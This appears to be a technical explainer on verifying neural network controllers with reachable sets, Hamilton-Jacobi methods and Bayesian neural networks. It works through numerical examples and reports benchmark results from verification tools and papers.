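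In *Closing the Loop*, Akinwande, Kochenderfer and Barrett (2026) use a program called CLIPPER, which normally computes one box per step. It applies linear bounds across many steps only where a box is too large to pass the check.

A *zonotope* keeps the dependence in the set itself. It consists of all points

c + α₁g₁ + α₂g₂ + … + αₖgₖ

where c is the centre, the vectors g₁ to gₖ are fixed, and each αᵢ can take any value between −1 and 1. In the running example, the starting range is 0.6α. The uncontrolled part of the next state is then 0.72α and the action is −0.42α. Because both contain the same α, their sum is 0.3α, and after another step it is 0.15α. The rotating square is no harder, since the verifier only has to rotate the vectors.

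Nonlinear functions require an additional term for the approximation error. Suppose the network's output is −0.7·tanh(x) instead of −0.7x. For x between −0.6 and 0.6, tanh(x) differs from 0.92x by at most 0.0154, so the next state is 0.556x plus an error of at most 0.0108. As a zonotope, this is 0.3336α + 0.0108β, where β is a new symbol for the error. It spans about ±0.345, and the true range is ±0.344. Each step adds at least one such symbol, and a large network can add one per neuron. Tools limit the number of symbols by merging the smallest terms into a box, which discards some of the dependence.

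A zonotope is also convex and symmetric about its centre, so it fits poorly around a curved set. Cars that start with slightly different headings, for example, end up spread along an arc. A *polynomial zonotope* can follow the arc because it allows products of the symbols, such as α² or αβ. *Taylor models* similarly express each state variable as a polynomial in the starting values, plus an interval that bounds the remaining error. Both describe curved sets well, but the number of possible terms rises steeply with the degree and the number of variables.

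The polynomial usually comes from a Taylor series, which is most accurate at the centre of the set. For tanh, the series up to the cubic term is x − x³/3. In the example above, it gives a range of ±0.357 for the next state, which is wider than the ±0.345 from a straight line fitted to the whole interval. The difference can be much larger on wide sets. *Chebyshev Polynomial Zonotope Abstractions for Certified Reachability of Learning-Enabled Systems* (Xie and Alanwar, 2026) approximates the sigmoid function 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ), whose values lie between 0 and 1, for x between −4 and 4. The Taylor polynomial of degree 4 is off by up to 0.82, and the one of degree 32 by up to 700. The function becomes infinite at ±πi, so its Taylor series around zero converges only up to a distance of π. Chebyshev polynomials, which fit the whole interval, have an error of 0.031 at degree 4 and less than a billionth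 at degree 32.

In complete control loops the improvement was smaller, because other parts of the set calculation also lose precision. At degree 4, Chebyshev polynomials allowed starting sets 7 to 22 percent wider for a pendulum and two damped oscillators, and up to 67 percent wider for a system with a neural network controller. Sometimes this changed whether the requirement could be proved. For one oscillator, the Taylor enclosures grew without bound at step 17 of 100, while the Chebyshev enclosures stayed tight enough to prove the requirement for all 100 steps.

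### What the tools can prove

The four tools in the 2026 competition combine these ideas in different ways. CORA uses polynomial zonotopes throughout. CROWN-Reach applies linear bounds to the network and Taylor models to the physics. JuliaReach combines Taylor models with zonotopes, and immrax propagates intervals or polytopes (sets with flat faces). Sasaki and colleagues report the following results on the 12 benchmarks, some of which have several versions.

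| Problem | State variables | Verdicts | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cruise control | 6 | Proved by all four | 0.1–3.2 s |
| Cart with a rotating weight, stay within limits | 4 | Proved by CORA, CROWN-Reach and JuliaReach | 2.9–66 s |
| Same cart, reach a target, two controllers | 4 | Proved by all four | 0.04–7.1 s |
| Car reaching a goal region | 4 | Proved by CORA, CROWN-Reach and JuliaReach | 7–11 s |
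| Aircraft avoiding an intruder, eight versions | 3, plus the last command | Three proved, five refuted | Under 0.4 s |
| Single pendulum | 2 | Proved by three; refuted by immrax for a continuously acting controller | 0.03–4.1 s |
| Double pendulum, less robust controller | 4 | Proved by CROWN-Reach and JuliaReach; CORA undecided | 67 s and 825 s |
| Double pendulum, more robust controller | 4 | Refuted by CORA, CROWN-Reach and JuliaReach | 0.4–5.6 s |
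| Airplane | 12 | Refuted by CORA, CROWN-Reach and JuliaReach | 1.9–6.8 s |
| Attitude of a rigid body | 6 | Proved by CORA, CROWN-Reach and JuliaReach; immrax's verdict unclear | 3.2–7.2 s |
| Quadrotor | 12 | Proved by CORA and CROWN-Reach; JuliaReach undecided | 33 s and 3,466 s |
| Robot passing an obstacle, standard training | 4 | Proved by CORA and CROWN-Reach | 412 s and 135 s |
| Same robot, robust training | 4 | Proved by all four | 2.3–33 s |
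| Cart and pole | 4 | Proved by CORA for a smaller starting set | 227 s |
| Spacecraft docking | 4 | CORA and JuliaReach undecided | None |

The result for immrax on the attitude problem is unclear because Sasaki and colleagues list it as a refutation in their table but describe it as a proof in the text.

The number of state variables is a poor predictor of how hard a problem is. The airplane has twelve, but refuting a requirement takes only one bad trajectory. JuliaReach found one within seven control steps by starting from the highest value of every variable. CORA first looks for violations in ordinary simulations. Because simulations contain rounding and integration errors, it then computes enclosures around the bad trajectory to confirm that it leaves the safe set.

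The cart and pole has only four variables, but its controller updates the action 50 times a second for ten seconds, and small errors accumulate over those 500 updates. CORA succeeded only after its developers shrank each starting range to 40 percent of its width, which left less than three percent of the original volume.

The docking problem has simple, linear dynamics, and Sasaki and colleagues attribute its difficulty to the nonlinear requirement, a speed limit that depends on the distance to the other craft. The initial margin is also thin. A craft that starts 70 metres away in both coordinates, moving at 0.28 metres per second in each, has a speed of 0.396 metres per second against a limit of 0.403, so an enclosure that overestimates the speed by two percent raises a false alarm. JuliaReach found a proof after its developers halved the starting speeds.

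Choosing a suitable training method can also make a controller much faster to verify. The obstacle problem has two robot controllers with the same architecture, a standard one trained on single points and a robust one trained on whole sets of uncertain states. CORA needed 412 seconds for the standard controller and 2.3 seconds for the robust one. CROWN-Reach had to divide the starting states into 640 pieces for the standard controller and 25 for the robust one.

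Akinwande, Kochenderfer and Barrett compared CLIPPER with five other programs on 12 instances from the 2025 competition. They replaced continuous motion with discrete steps, which can change whether a requirement holds. In discrete time, eight of the requirements hold and four fail, and the competition's tools had proved three of those four for continuous motion. CLIPPER proved six of the eight and computed reachable sets for the four that fail. It therefore handled ten instances, compared with eight for CORA and seven for immrax.

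No program in the comparison could verify the remaining two instances, the quadrotor and the docking problem. For the quadrotor, this applies only to the discrete-time version, since CORA and CROWN-Reach verified the continuous-time one.

CLIPPER can split intermediate states as well as starting states. With 96 pieces either way, splitting both made the final sets 1.4 to 1.7 times smaller than splitting only the starting states. CLIPPER can also split neurons but never did, because most of the error came from the dynamics. On the car problem, for example, only seven of the controller's 500 neurons could be either on or off within the computed ranges. CORA still produced the tightest sets on six instances and CLIPPER on two, because the wrapping effect loosens CLIPPER's boxes whenever a vehicle turns.

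Controllers that work from camera images remain much harder to verify. In one emergency braking problem, a generative network replaces the camera. Earlier researchers had divided the possible distances and speeds into 10,000 cells and had neither proved nor refuted safety for 3,868 of them. Akinwande and colleagues settled 1,116 of these cells with CLIPPER, but a simple stopping-distance calculation that ignores the network's behavior was enough for 1,105 of them.

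### Working backwards from the danger

A verifier can also start from the unsafe states and compute which states lead to them. In the running example, the next state is unsafe only if |x| is now at least 2.4, and the state two steps ahead is unsafe only if |x| is now at least 4.8. Each further step back gives a set farther from the starting range of ±0.6, so the system is safe.

Disturbances complicate this because they can give a state several possible successors. Suppose the running example becomes x(t+1) = 0.5x(t) + d(t), with a push d between −0.1 and 0.1, and the goal is |x| ≤ 0.2. From x = 0.5, the next state lies between 0.15 and 0.35, so the system may or may not reach the goal. The states that *may* reach it in one step are those with |x| ≤ 0.6, but only those with |x| ≤ 0.2 *must* reach it.

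Akinwande, Katz and colleagues (2026), in *The FABRIC Strategy for Verifying Neural Feedback Systems*, use the "may" set for avoiding danger and the "must" set for reaching a goal. An approximation of the states that may lead to danger can safely be too large, but an approximation of the states that must lead to the goal cannot, because the proof would then include states that miss the goal.

Running a neural network backwards is difficult because many inputs can produce the same output. FABRIC avoids this by writing one step of the closed loop as a mixed-integer program and finding, for each state variable, the smallest and largest values from which the system can reach the target. These values form a box. The approximations of the network and the dynamics are tighter within this box, so solving the problem again shrinks it further. On the attitude problem, repeating this reduced the volume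 by a factor of about 200.

For the "must" set, the most successful version draws sample states from the box just computed and keeps those whose successors all lie in the target. It fits a smaller box among them, then uses forward analysis to prove that every state in this box reaches the target. It uses the samples only to choose the candidate box, so they cannot make the result unsound.

FABRIC then combines the two directions. On the 50-step car problem, it computes 47 steps forward from the start and three backward. To prove that the car reaches its goal, it checks that the forward set at step 47 lies inside the "must" set. To prove that the car avoids danger, it checks that the first 47 forward sets contain no unsafe state and that the last of them contains no state that may become unsafe within three steps.

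With the largest of three controllers, forward analysis alone took 2,928 seconds to verify the car. FABRIC took 794 seconds, 385 for the goal and 409 for avoidance, so it was almost four times as fast. On the cart with the rotating weight, forward analysis took only two or three seconds, and FABRIC took several times longer. FABRIC also took about twice as long on the attitude problem, where the "must" sets were slow to compute. In a separate test with five backward steps, computing those sets took about an hour and a half, compared with two to three minutes for the car. Backward analysis is therefore worth trying when the last few forward steps take up most of the time, but it does not save time on every problem.

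### The best action against the worst disturbance

*Hamilton-Jacobi reachability* also works backwards, but it computes a number for each state instead of a set of states. Let l(x) be a function that is positive at safe states and zero or negative at unsafe ones, such as the distance to the nearest unsafe state. The *value function* V(x, t) is the smallest value l reaches between time t and the horizon T, starting from state x at time t, if the controller takes the best possible actions and the disturbance is the worst possible. A controller can guarantee safety until T exactly when V(x, t) is positive.

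In discrete time, the calculation begins with V(x, T) = l(x) and proceeds backwards:

V(x, t) = min( l(x), max over u of min over d of V(f(x, u, d), t+1) )

In the running example with an actuator limit of 0.2, a disturbance of at most 0.05 and l(x) = 1.2 − |x|, all states with |x| below 1.2 are safe at the horizon. One step earlier, the best action against the worst disturbance turns a large deviation |x| into 1.2|x| − 0.15, so |x| must be below 1.125. Two steps before the horizon the bound is 1.063, three steps before it is 1.010, and it approaches 0.75 as the horizon grows. The starting range of ±0.6 lies within this bound. If the disturbance could be as large as 0.1, the bound would approach 0.5, and no controller could keep a system that starts at 0.6 safe forever.

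To verify a particular network, the engineer replaces the maximum over u with the network's action. If a state is unsafe under the network but safe under the best action, the engineer has reason to retrain the controller. If even the best action leaves the state unsafe, the system needs a stronger actuator or a different requirement.

In continuous time, the value function satisfies a partial differential equation:

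min( ∂V/∂t + max over u of min over d of ∇V·f(x, u, d), l(x) − V ) = 0

with V(x, T) = l(x) at the horizon. At each state, either V equals l, because the worst moment is now, or V stays constant along the best trajectory, because the worst moment is still to come.

The standard way to solve the equation is on a grid. This handles nonlinear dynamics and unsafe sets of any shape, without the wrapping effect. But with 100 points per axis, three state variables need a million grid points and six need 10¹². At four bytes per value, storing a single time step for six variables would take four terabytes. The quadrotor's twelve variables would need 10²⁴ points. A grid solution is also approximate, so a state should count as safe only if its value is positive by more than the grid error.

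DeepReach, which Somil Bansal and Claire Tomlin introduced in 2021, replaces the grid with a neural network that takes a state and a time and outputs an estimate of V. Training adjusts the network until it approximately satisfies the equation at randomly chosen states and times. Its memory use depends on the size of the network instead of the number of grid points. Bansal and Tomlin applied it to problems with nine and ten state variables.

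However, a small average error in the equation does not limit the error of V at any particular state. If the network outputs 0.01 where the true value is −0.01, it labels an unsafe state as safe. One way to rule this out is to prove two inequalities for all states and times:

V(x, t) ≤ l(x)

∂V/∂t + min over d of ∇V·f(x, π(x), d) ≥ 0

The first inequality ensures that V is positive only at safe states, and the second that V never falls along a trajectory. Together they make V a time-dependent barrier function, even if V is not the true value function. A verifier can check both inequalities by branch and bound, although this again takes a lot of computation in high dimensions. Testing the learned function on sampled trajectories instead supports only a statistical claim.

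### Controllers that misjudge the state

So far the controller has known the true state, but real machines estimate it from cameras and other sensors. The worst-case calculation above cannot simply treat the estimation error as another disturbance, because it uses the true state to choose the best action. *Robust Verification of Controllers under State Uncertainty via Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability Analysis* (Lin, Pinto and Bansal, 2025) avoids this problem by fixing the controller. It joins the sensor, the estimator and the controller into one closed loop, whose only remaining inputs are the disturbance and the estimation error. The calculation then assumes the worst values for both and has no action to choose.

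For a neural network controller, the method uses α,β-CROWN to bound the actions the network might take for any estimate within the permitted error of the true state. It then computes the value function using the worst action within those bounds. This can make a safe state look unsafe, but not the reverse.

One of Lin and colleagues' test cases is an aircraft that taxis at five metres per second and must stay within ten metres of the runway's centreline for 20 seconds. A neural network estimates its position and heading from camera images, and a simple formula turns these estimates into a steering command. They took bounds on the estimation errors from a set of simulated test images. The aircraft was safe from its starting state when the bounds contained 99.68 percent of the observed errors, but not when they contained 99.7 percent. Other settings of the steering formula remained safe with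 the wider bounds. The result depends heavily on rare errors, and a proof for a given bound does not cover images on which the estimator's error exceeds it.

Their second case is a lunar rover that navigates in the dark. Its possible position error grows by ten centimetres per second in each coordinate until it switches on its headlights, which costs energy. For every state, Lin and colleagues computed how long the rover can drive before it has to switch them on. The network had learned to imitate a planning algorithm. It needed the lights slightly earlier than the algorithm did, partly because the imitation was imperfect and partly because the bounds on the network's actions are loose.

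They also compared their method with NNV, a tool that propagates sets, on a simplified rover with three state variables. The sets of potentially unsafe states that NNV computed were 1.9 times as large as theirs for a horizon of half a second and 3.2 times as large for 2.5 seconds. NNV took about 15 minutes on 24 processor cores, and the grid method took 27 seconds on a graphics card. A grid over three variables still takes little computation, so the comparison does not carry over to larger systems.

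### When to prefer reachable sets to a certificate

Reachable sets work best when the task ends at a known time and the starting states lie close together. They can handle moving obstacles, because the unsafe set can change at every step. Most of the competition's proofs took seconds, so an engineer can check many versions of a controller in a day.

A Lyapunov certificate takes longer to prove than a reachability result but can cover far more. The cart and pole is an example, although the two proofs concern different controllers and models. CORA's reachability proof took less than four minutes, but it covers only the first ten seconds and only carts that start within four centimetres of the centre. The Lyapunov proof by the two-stage method took 21 hours and covers a whole region of attraction for all time. Hamilton-Jacobi methods suit systems with up to about four state variables, especially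 if the engineer wants to know whether any controller could do better.

An engineer can also combine the methods by computing reachable sets until one lies entirely inside an invariant set that a certificate has already established. The reachable sets then cover the approach to the target, including any obstacles and deadlines, and the certificate covers everything afterwards. Because the certificate only has to hold near the target, a simple quadratic function is often enough.

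## How a Bayesian neural network represents uncertainty in a controller

Every proof so far has treated the network's weights as known numbers. But training data are limited, and many settings of the weights may fit them about equally well. A *Bayesian neural network* gives every setting a probability, so its output for a given state is a distribution instead of a single value. Engineers hope a wide distribution will show when a controller has reached a situation its training did not cover.

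### From prior to posterior

The engineer starts with a *prior*, p(w), a distribution over the weights w chosen before any data arrive. The *likelihood*, p(D | w), is the probability of the training data D if the weights are w. Bayes' rule combines the two into the *posterior*, the distribution over weights after the data have been taken into account:

p(w | D) = p(D | w)·p(w) / p(D)

The denominator p(D), called the evidence, is the likelihood averaged over the prior. To predict an output y for a state x, the network averages over the posterior, which gives the *predictive distribution*:

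p(y | x, D) = ∫ p(y | x, w)·p(w | D) dw

Suppose the controller in the running example, u = −wx, learns its weight w by imitating a human operator. Before seeing any data, the engineer expects w to be about 1, with a standard deviation of 0.5. The engineer then records three of the operator's corrections at x = 0.6. Their average is −0.36, which w = 0.6 fits best. Individual corrections vary around the operator's usual response with a standard deviation of 0.3.

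When all the distributions are normal, the posterior mean is an average of the estimates, each weighted by its *precision*, which is one divided by its variance. The prior has a precision of 1/0.5² = 4. Each demonstration adds x²/0.3² = 4, so the three together add 12. The posterior mean is (4 × 1 + 12 × 0.6)/16 = 0.7, and the posterior standard deviation is 1/√16 = 0.25. At x = 0.6, the action −0.6w has a mean of −0.42 and a standard deviation of 0.15.

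### Missing data and noise in the world

The 0.15 is *epistemic* uncertainty, which comes from a lack of knowledge and shrinks as data accumulate. The operator's scatter of 0.3 is *aleatoric* uncertainty, or noise, which Yan, Mei and colleagues (2025), in *Bayesian Learning in Structural Dynamics*, describe as irreducible even with more data. In the predictive distribution, the noise enters through p(y | x, w) and the lack of knowledge through p(w | D). Their variances add:

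variance of y = (noise variance, averaged over w) + (variance of the mean output as w varies)

For the operator's next correction at x = 0.6, this gives a variance of 0.09 + 0.0225 = 0.1125, or a standard deviation of 0.34. With 300 demonstrations instead of three, the epistemic standard deviation would fall from 0.15 to 0.017, but the total would still be 0.30. An engineer who looked only at the total could not tell whether the controller needed more data.

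### Why the reported uncertainty depends on the architecture

At x = 0 the action is −w × 0 = 0 for every w, so the model has no epistemic uncertainty there. This certainty comes from the formula u = −wx, and the engineer recorded no data at x = 0 to check it against. The operator may well habitually push slightly to one side even when the machine is on target, but the formula cannot represent that.

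Adding a single weight changes this. Let u = −wx + b, where the offset b has a prior mean of 0 and a prior standard deviation of 0.5. After the same three demonstrations, the epistemic standard deviation at x = 0.6 is 0.17, hardly different from before, but at x = 0 it is 0.28 instead of zero. The value at x = 0 also depends on the prior, and would have been 0.05 if the engineer had given b a prior standard deviation of 0.05.

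Larger networks have a less visible version of this problem. A network's final layer receives features, which are numbers that the earlier layers compute from the input. If those layers turn a familiar and an unfamiliar scene into the same features, a model that represents uncertainty only in its final layer gives the same uncertainty for both. Saavedra-Ruiz, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Coherent Moment Propagation*, treat this "feature collapse" as a weakness of robot controllers trained only to predict motions, because such a network may discard everything about the scene that it doesn't need for the motion. They feed the final layer additional features that the network has already computed, with output weights of zero, so the predicted actions stay the same but the uncertainty estimates improve.

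In practice the architecture may matter more than the shape of the prior. In *What Are Bayesian Neural Network Posteriors Really Like?*, Izmailov, Vikram and colleagues (2021) classified film reviews with three families of priors over the weights and got accuracies of 86.3, 86.6 and 86.9 percent. But the test reviews resembled the training data, and the offset b shows that the prior can decide the answer where there are no data.

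### A random controller or an uncertain model of the machine

The uncertain weights can belong to the controller or to a model of the dynamics. Lechner and colleagues study Bayesian controllers, in which a network with weights drawn from the posterior chooses the action. The actions are therefore random, even though the machine's dynamics are known exactly. In *Probabilistic Reach-Avoid for Bayesian Neural Networks* (2023), Wicker, Laurenti and colleagues instead use a deterministic controller and a Bayesian network that predicts the machine's next state.

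Uncertainty about the controller and uncertainty about the machine can produce identical mathematics. In the running example, an uncertain controller weight gives x(t+1) = (1.2 − w)x(t), where the factor 1.2 − w has a mean of 0.5 and a standard deviation of 0.25. If w is instead fixed at 0.7 and the machine's own growth factor, a, is uncertain, with a mean of 1.2 and the same standard deviation, the equation becomes x(t+1) = (a − 0.7)x(t), and the factor a − 0.7 has the same distribution as before.

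But the engineer can remove the uncertainty only in the first case, by setting w to 0.7, which restores the controller proved safe in the first section. In the second case, if the machine's actual value of a is above 1.7, the deviation will grow whatever the engineer assumes. Only measuring the machine, or using a controller that works for a wider range of a, can help.

A Bayesian controller also doesn't have to act randomly. *Uncertainty Aware Learning from Demonstrations in Multiple Contexts using Bayesian Neural Networks* (2019) samples many sets of weights, uses them to estimate the expert's action, and uses the spread of their predictions as a separate measure of uncertainty about the situation. Averaging the predictions can also be dangerous. If half the sampled networks would steer left around a pillar and half right, the average action is to drive straight into it.

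Dynamics models that represent uncertainty became popular in reinforcement learning because they need less data. The method in *Deep Reinforcement Learning in a Handful of Trials using Probabilistic Dynamics Models* (Chua, Calandra and colleagues, 2018) matched the final performance of leading methods on several simulated tasks. On one, a running robot, it needed 8 times fewer samples than one competing method and 125 times fewer than another. These results cover learning speed and average reward, not safety.

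### One draw per run or one at every step

A simulation with uncertain weights can draw the weights once and keep them for the whole run, or draw new ones at every step. Both methods give the same distribution of states after one step, but the distributions can differ greatly after that.

If w is drawn once per run, the deviation in the running example grows without limit when w is below 0.2, because the factor 1.2 − w is then above 1. Since 0.2 is two standard deviations below the mean, about 2.3 percent of runs eventually become unsafe. If w is redrawn at every step, the next draw usually corrects a bad weight. The expected next value of V = (|x|/1.2)²⁰ is then 0.9985V, so by the supermartingale bound from the section on certificates, the probability of ever becoming unsafe from x = 0.6 is at most 0.5²⁰, less than one in a million. Redrawing w at every step therefore makes the same posterior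 look more than 20,000 times safer than drawing it once per run.

The error can also go the other way. Suppose w is fixed at 0.7 and only the offset b is uncertain, with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 0.1. If b stays constant, the system settles at 2b and becomes unsafe only if b is above 0.6 or below −0.6, which has a probability of about two in a billion. If b is redrawn at every step, it acts like the unfading noise in the section on certificates, and the system is certain to become unsafe eventually.

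A Bayesian controller can draw its weights once per run or redraw them at every step, and the simulation should match the program that will run. A machine's dynamics usually follow one law that the engineer doesn't know, so a Bayesian model of the dynamics should keep its weights fixed during a run. *SJEPA* (2026), a method for learning dynamics, draws one model for each simulated run and redraws only the noise, because changing the model at every step would add "artificial temporal variation".

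Wicker and colleagues nevertheless redraw the weights at every step, which they note is common. Redrawing makes the next state depend only on the current state and action, so they can calculate the probability of success backwards from the goal. If the weights were fixed, earlier states would carry information about them, and the calculation would have to include the weights as additional state variables. Their probabilities are therefore correct for a machine whose behaviour is redrawn at every step, and may be far off for a machine with fixed but unknown dynamics.

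The same mistake can happen inside the calculation of a single action. Many recent robot controllers turn random numbers into a motion through T small corrections. If one weight error shifts every correction by ε/T, the shifts add up to ε and the variance is ε². If the program treats the errors as independent, it adds T variances of ε²/T² and gets only ε²/T. Saavedra-Ruiz and colleagues proved that an earlier method, BayesDiff, has this fault. In a two-dimensional test with 100 corrections, its variance was 1/46 of the value they obtained from 4,000 sampled sets of weights. Their own method tracks how the weights and the partly finished motion vary together, and its variance came within one percent of the sampled value.

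### Approximating the posterior

The running example has an exact posterior because its output is linear in w. In a real network, the evidence p(D) is an integral over thousands or millions of weights and has no known formula, so engineers have to approximate the posterior.

*Hamiltonian Monte Carlo* draws samples from the posterior over the weights. The algorithm treats the weights as the position of a particle on a landscape whose valleys are the probable weights. It gives the particle a random push, follows its motion for many small steps, and then accepts or rejects the end point. With enough samples the result approaches the true posterior, but every small step requires a gradient over the entire training set. For an image classifier, Izmailov and colleagues needed 70,248 such steps per sample and used 512 specialised processors. The computation took the equivalent of more than 60 million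 passes through the data, and they recommend the method only as a research tool. Small control problems require much less computation. Wicker and colleagues used the method for a dynamics model with 50 hidden neurons, and training the model and an initial controller took about ten minutes.

*Variational inference* replaces sampling with optimisation. The engineer chooses a simple family of distributions q(w), usually an independent normal distribution for each weight, and the training algorithm looks for the member closest to the posterior. It measures closeness by the Kullback-Leibler divergence, KL, which it cannot compute directly. It relies on the identity

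log p(D) = ELBO(q) + KL(q ‖ posterior)

The left side doesn't depend on q, so raising the evidence lower bound, the first term on the right, reduces the divergence by the same amount. Each weight now needs a mean and a spread, which doubles the number of learnable parameters (*Uncertainty quantification for trustworthy deep learning*, 2026).

Treating the weights as independent distorts the uncertainty estimate. In the version of the running example with an offset, the three demonstrations constrain the combination b − 0.6w fairly well but constrain w and b separately only weakly, so the two are strongly correlated. The best independent approximation gives an epistemic standard deviation of 0.22 at x = 0.6 and 0.16 at x = 0, while the exact values are 0.17 and 0.28. The approximation therefore assigns less uncertainty where there are no data than where there are.

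*Monte Carlo dropout* switches off randomly chosen neurons during training and again during use, and takes the spread of the outputs as the uncertainty. It needs only one trained network, evaluated several times. But the spread depends on the dropout rate, which the engineer chooses. Suppose the weight in the running example is 0 with 10 percent probability and 0.778 otherwise. Its mean is 0.7 and its standard deviation is 0.23. If the rate is fixed, the standard deviation stays at a third of the mean however many demonstrations the engineer collects.

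A *deep ensemble* consists of several networks trained from different random starting points, and the differences between their predictions measure the uncertainty. Training five members takes five times as much computation as training one. Izmailov and colleagues found that an ensemble's predictions were closer to those of Hamiltonian Monte Carlo than those of standard variational inference were. However, the members' predictions differ only if training leads to different solutions. In the running example the training error has a single minimum, so all members would end up with the same weight and the measured uncertainty would be zero. Training each member on a different random selection of the data avoids complete agreement, at least when there are enough data to vary.

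A *Bayesian last layer* treats all but the final layer as fixed. The output is then linear in the uncertain weights, and the exact formulas apply again. Boca de Giuli, La Bella and colleagues (2026), in *Goal-oriented safe active learning for predictive control using Bayesian recurrent neural networks*, use this for *model predictive control*, in which the controller repeatedly plans a short way ahead with a model of the system. Their model is a recurrent network, one with an internal memory, and its output for a vector of features x has the variance

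σ²·xᵀΛ⁻¹x

Here σ describes the measurement noise, and the matrix Λ grows by xxᵀ with every measurement. In the running example, the prior contributes 0.36 to Λ and the data contribute 3 × 0.6² = 1.08, for a total of 1.44. Then 0.09/1.44 = 0.0625, which is the square of 0.25. The formula also gives zero at x = 0, as in the running example. Each update needs little enough computation to be done while the machine is running, but the reported uncertainty doesn't include any error in the frozen layers.

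| Method | Cost | Main distortion |
|---|---|---|
| Hamiltonian Monte Carlo | Thousands of gradients over all the data per sample in large networks | Little, if it runs long enough |
| Variational inference | Twice the learnable parameters, plus sampling during use | Misses correlations and separate solutions; usually too narrow |
| Monte Carlo dropout | One network, several evaluations per action | Spread depends on the chosen dropout rate |
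| Deep ensemble | One full training run per member | A few solutions represent the whole posterior |
| Bayesian last layer | A small matrix update per measurement | No uncertainty about the earlier layers |

Miani (2026) concludes in *Calibrating your confidence requires thinking of all the ways you could be wrong* that Bayesian deep learning "over-promises but under-delivers", because rich distributions over the weights require too much computation and very simple ones have little advantage over fixed weights.

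### Does the confidence match the errors?

A model is *calibrated* if its stated probabilities match the observed frequencies. For example, its 90 percent intervals should contain the true value 90 percent of the time. A model can pass this test on data similar to its training data but fail on other data, and a controller most needs reliable uncertainty estimates in unfamiliar situations.

Izmailov and colleagues found that Hamiltonian Monte Carlo was more accurate on ordinary test images than every alternative they tried, including an ensemble of 50 networks. But it was the worst of the methods when they blurred the images or added noise and other corruptions, and under strong corruption even a single ordinary network did better. A simple example shows one possible cause. If a pixel is black in every training image, the weight on that pixel never affects the training error, so its posterior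 is the same as its prior. When noise brightens the pixel, the model multiplies its value by an essentially random weight.

They also tested whether low confidence reveals unfamiliar images. The score is the probability that a randomly chosen unfamiliar image receives lower confidence than a randomly chosen familiar one, so guessing would score 0.5.

| Unfamiliar images | Hamiltonian Monte Carlo | Deep ensemble | Specialised detector (Mahalanobis) |
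|---|---|---|---|
| Other everyday objects | 0.857 | 0.853 | 0.882 |
| House numbers | 0.881 | 0.853 | 0.991 |

Even the near-exact posterior was more confident about the unfamiliar image than the familiar one in about one pair out of eight. A detector built to spot unfamiliar images did better, especially on the house numbers.

More recent studies also find that the answer depends on the approximation. *Natural gradient descent for improving variational inference based classification of radio galaxies* (2025) compared Hamiltonian Monte Carlo with two variational methods. One of these, iVON, recognised visible-light photographs as unfamiliar but could not reliably distinguish radio images from another survey. Hamiltonian Monte Carlo did this harder task most reliably. A controller probably meets subtle changes, such as a worn tyre or a low sun, more often than obvious ones. *VIKING* (2025),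 a newer variational method, was better calibrated than an ensemble of five networks for a similar amount of computation, but the ensemble's predictions were more accurate.

*Confidence-Uncertainty Boundary Calibration for Bayesian Deep Learning in Medical Image Analysis* (2026) attributes the overconfidence of variational networks on unfamiliar inputs to the approximation they use rather than to Bayesian inference itself. But the method closest to exact inference did worst on corrupted images, which suggests that the approximation is only part of the explanation.

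There is much less evidence from control. *Integrating Bayesian methods with neural network–based model predictive control* (Karacelik, 2025) found only 28 publications on the combination in a large database. The reported gains were "fragmented", the studies compared their methods with inconsistent baselines, and few analysed reliability. Controllers also need a stricter test than image classifiers. As *SJEPA* notes, a model that is well calibrated one step ahead can be badly calibrated over many steps, because each uncertain prediction becomes the input to the next.

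Wicker and colleagues show how a poor approximation of the posterior can affect a safety claim. They trained two dynamics models for a robot that has to reach a goal without hitting an obstacle, one with Hamiltonian Monte Carlo and one with variational inference. The variational model's estimated epistemic uncertainty was five to ten times lower. Averaged over all states, the proved lower bound on the probability of success was 0.40 with the variational model and 0.21 with the Hamiltonian Monte Carlo model. The simulated success rates were much closer, at 83 and 79 percent. Each model had its own controller, which may also have affected the bounds, but the researchers attribute the higher bound to the lower uncertainty estimates, since variational inference is known to underestimate uncertainty. When they optimised both controllers for the bound, the two bounds were almost equal, at 0.76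 and 0.79.

### Some probability on every action

A normal distribution gives some probability to every interval, however far from the mean. The action −wx in the running example therefore has no upper or lower limit unless x is zero. From x = 0.6, an action of 0.48 or more makes the next state unsafe. Such an action is at least six standard deviations above the mean and has a probability of about one in a billion, but sure safety requires a probability of zero. For this reason, Lechner and colleagues call Bayesian networks with normally distributed weights "unsafe by default", and they restrict the weights to fix the problem.

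Physical limits on the actuator do not necessarily help. If the action cannot exceed 0.2 in either direction, a run of bad draws can still push the state from 0.6 to 0.92 and then to 1.304. The limits prevent this only if no permitted action can make the machine unsafe, in which case it would be safe under any controller.

A narrow posterior does not prove that a controller is safe either, because it shows how well the data determine the weights, not what the resulting actions do. If a thousand demonstrations come from an operator who corrects too weakly, with w = 0.1, the posterior will be narrow and centred close to 0.1. The model's predictions of the operator's actions will be confident and well calibrated, but the deviation will still grow without limit if the controller follows them.

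### Uncertainty as a signal to slow down

Defenders of Bayesian controllers can argue that a warning is useful even if it proves nothing, because a controller can respond to unreliable predictions by slowing down, gathering data or handing over to something simpler. Boca de Giuli and colleagues use uncertainty in planning by letting their controller visit a state only if the whole interval of plausible outputs lies within the safety limits. Large uncertainty therefore keeps the controller further from the limits, and it can gradually move closer as measurements reduce that uncertainty. In a simulated district heating system, it stayed within all the limits and cost about as much to run as a controller with complete knowledge of the system.

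They also prove that the limits hold at all times with at least a chosen probability. The proof assumes that the frozen part of the network describes the system correctly, that the engineer knows a bound on the error of the initial guess, and that the measurement noise is suitably limited. It doesn't require the prior to be correct.

*Learning to Adapt Control Barrier Functions Under Epistemic and Aleatoric Uncertainty* (Kim, Kee and Panagou, 2025) uses an ensemble of four neural networks to adjust a safety filter. The filter's control barrier function contains a constant α. A small α makes the machine approach the boundary of its safe set slowly, while a large one can leave it with no permitted action near an obstacle. The networks predict how much risk and delay each candidate value of α would cause over the next few moments. The program rejects a value if the networks disagree too much,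 which indicates epistemic uncertainty, or if any of them predicts too high an average risk across the worst one percent of outcomes. It then picks the remaining value with the least predicted delay.

In a thousand simulated trials per system, the method brought a wheeled robot to its goal in 93.6 percent of cases, a planar quadrotor in 96.7 percent and a three-dimensional quadrotor in 99.7 percent, with no collisions. The better of two fixed settings brought them to their goals in 22.7, 1.6 and 46.4 percent of cases, respectively. The comparison doesn't isolate the benefit of the uncertainty tests, because the fixed settings could not adapt.

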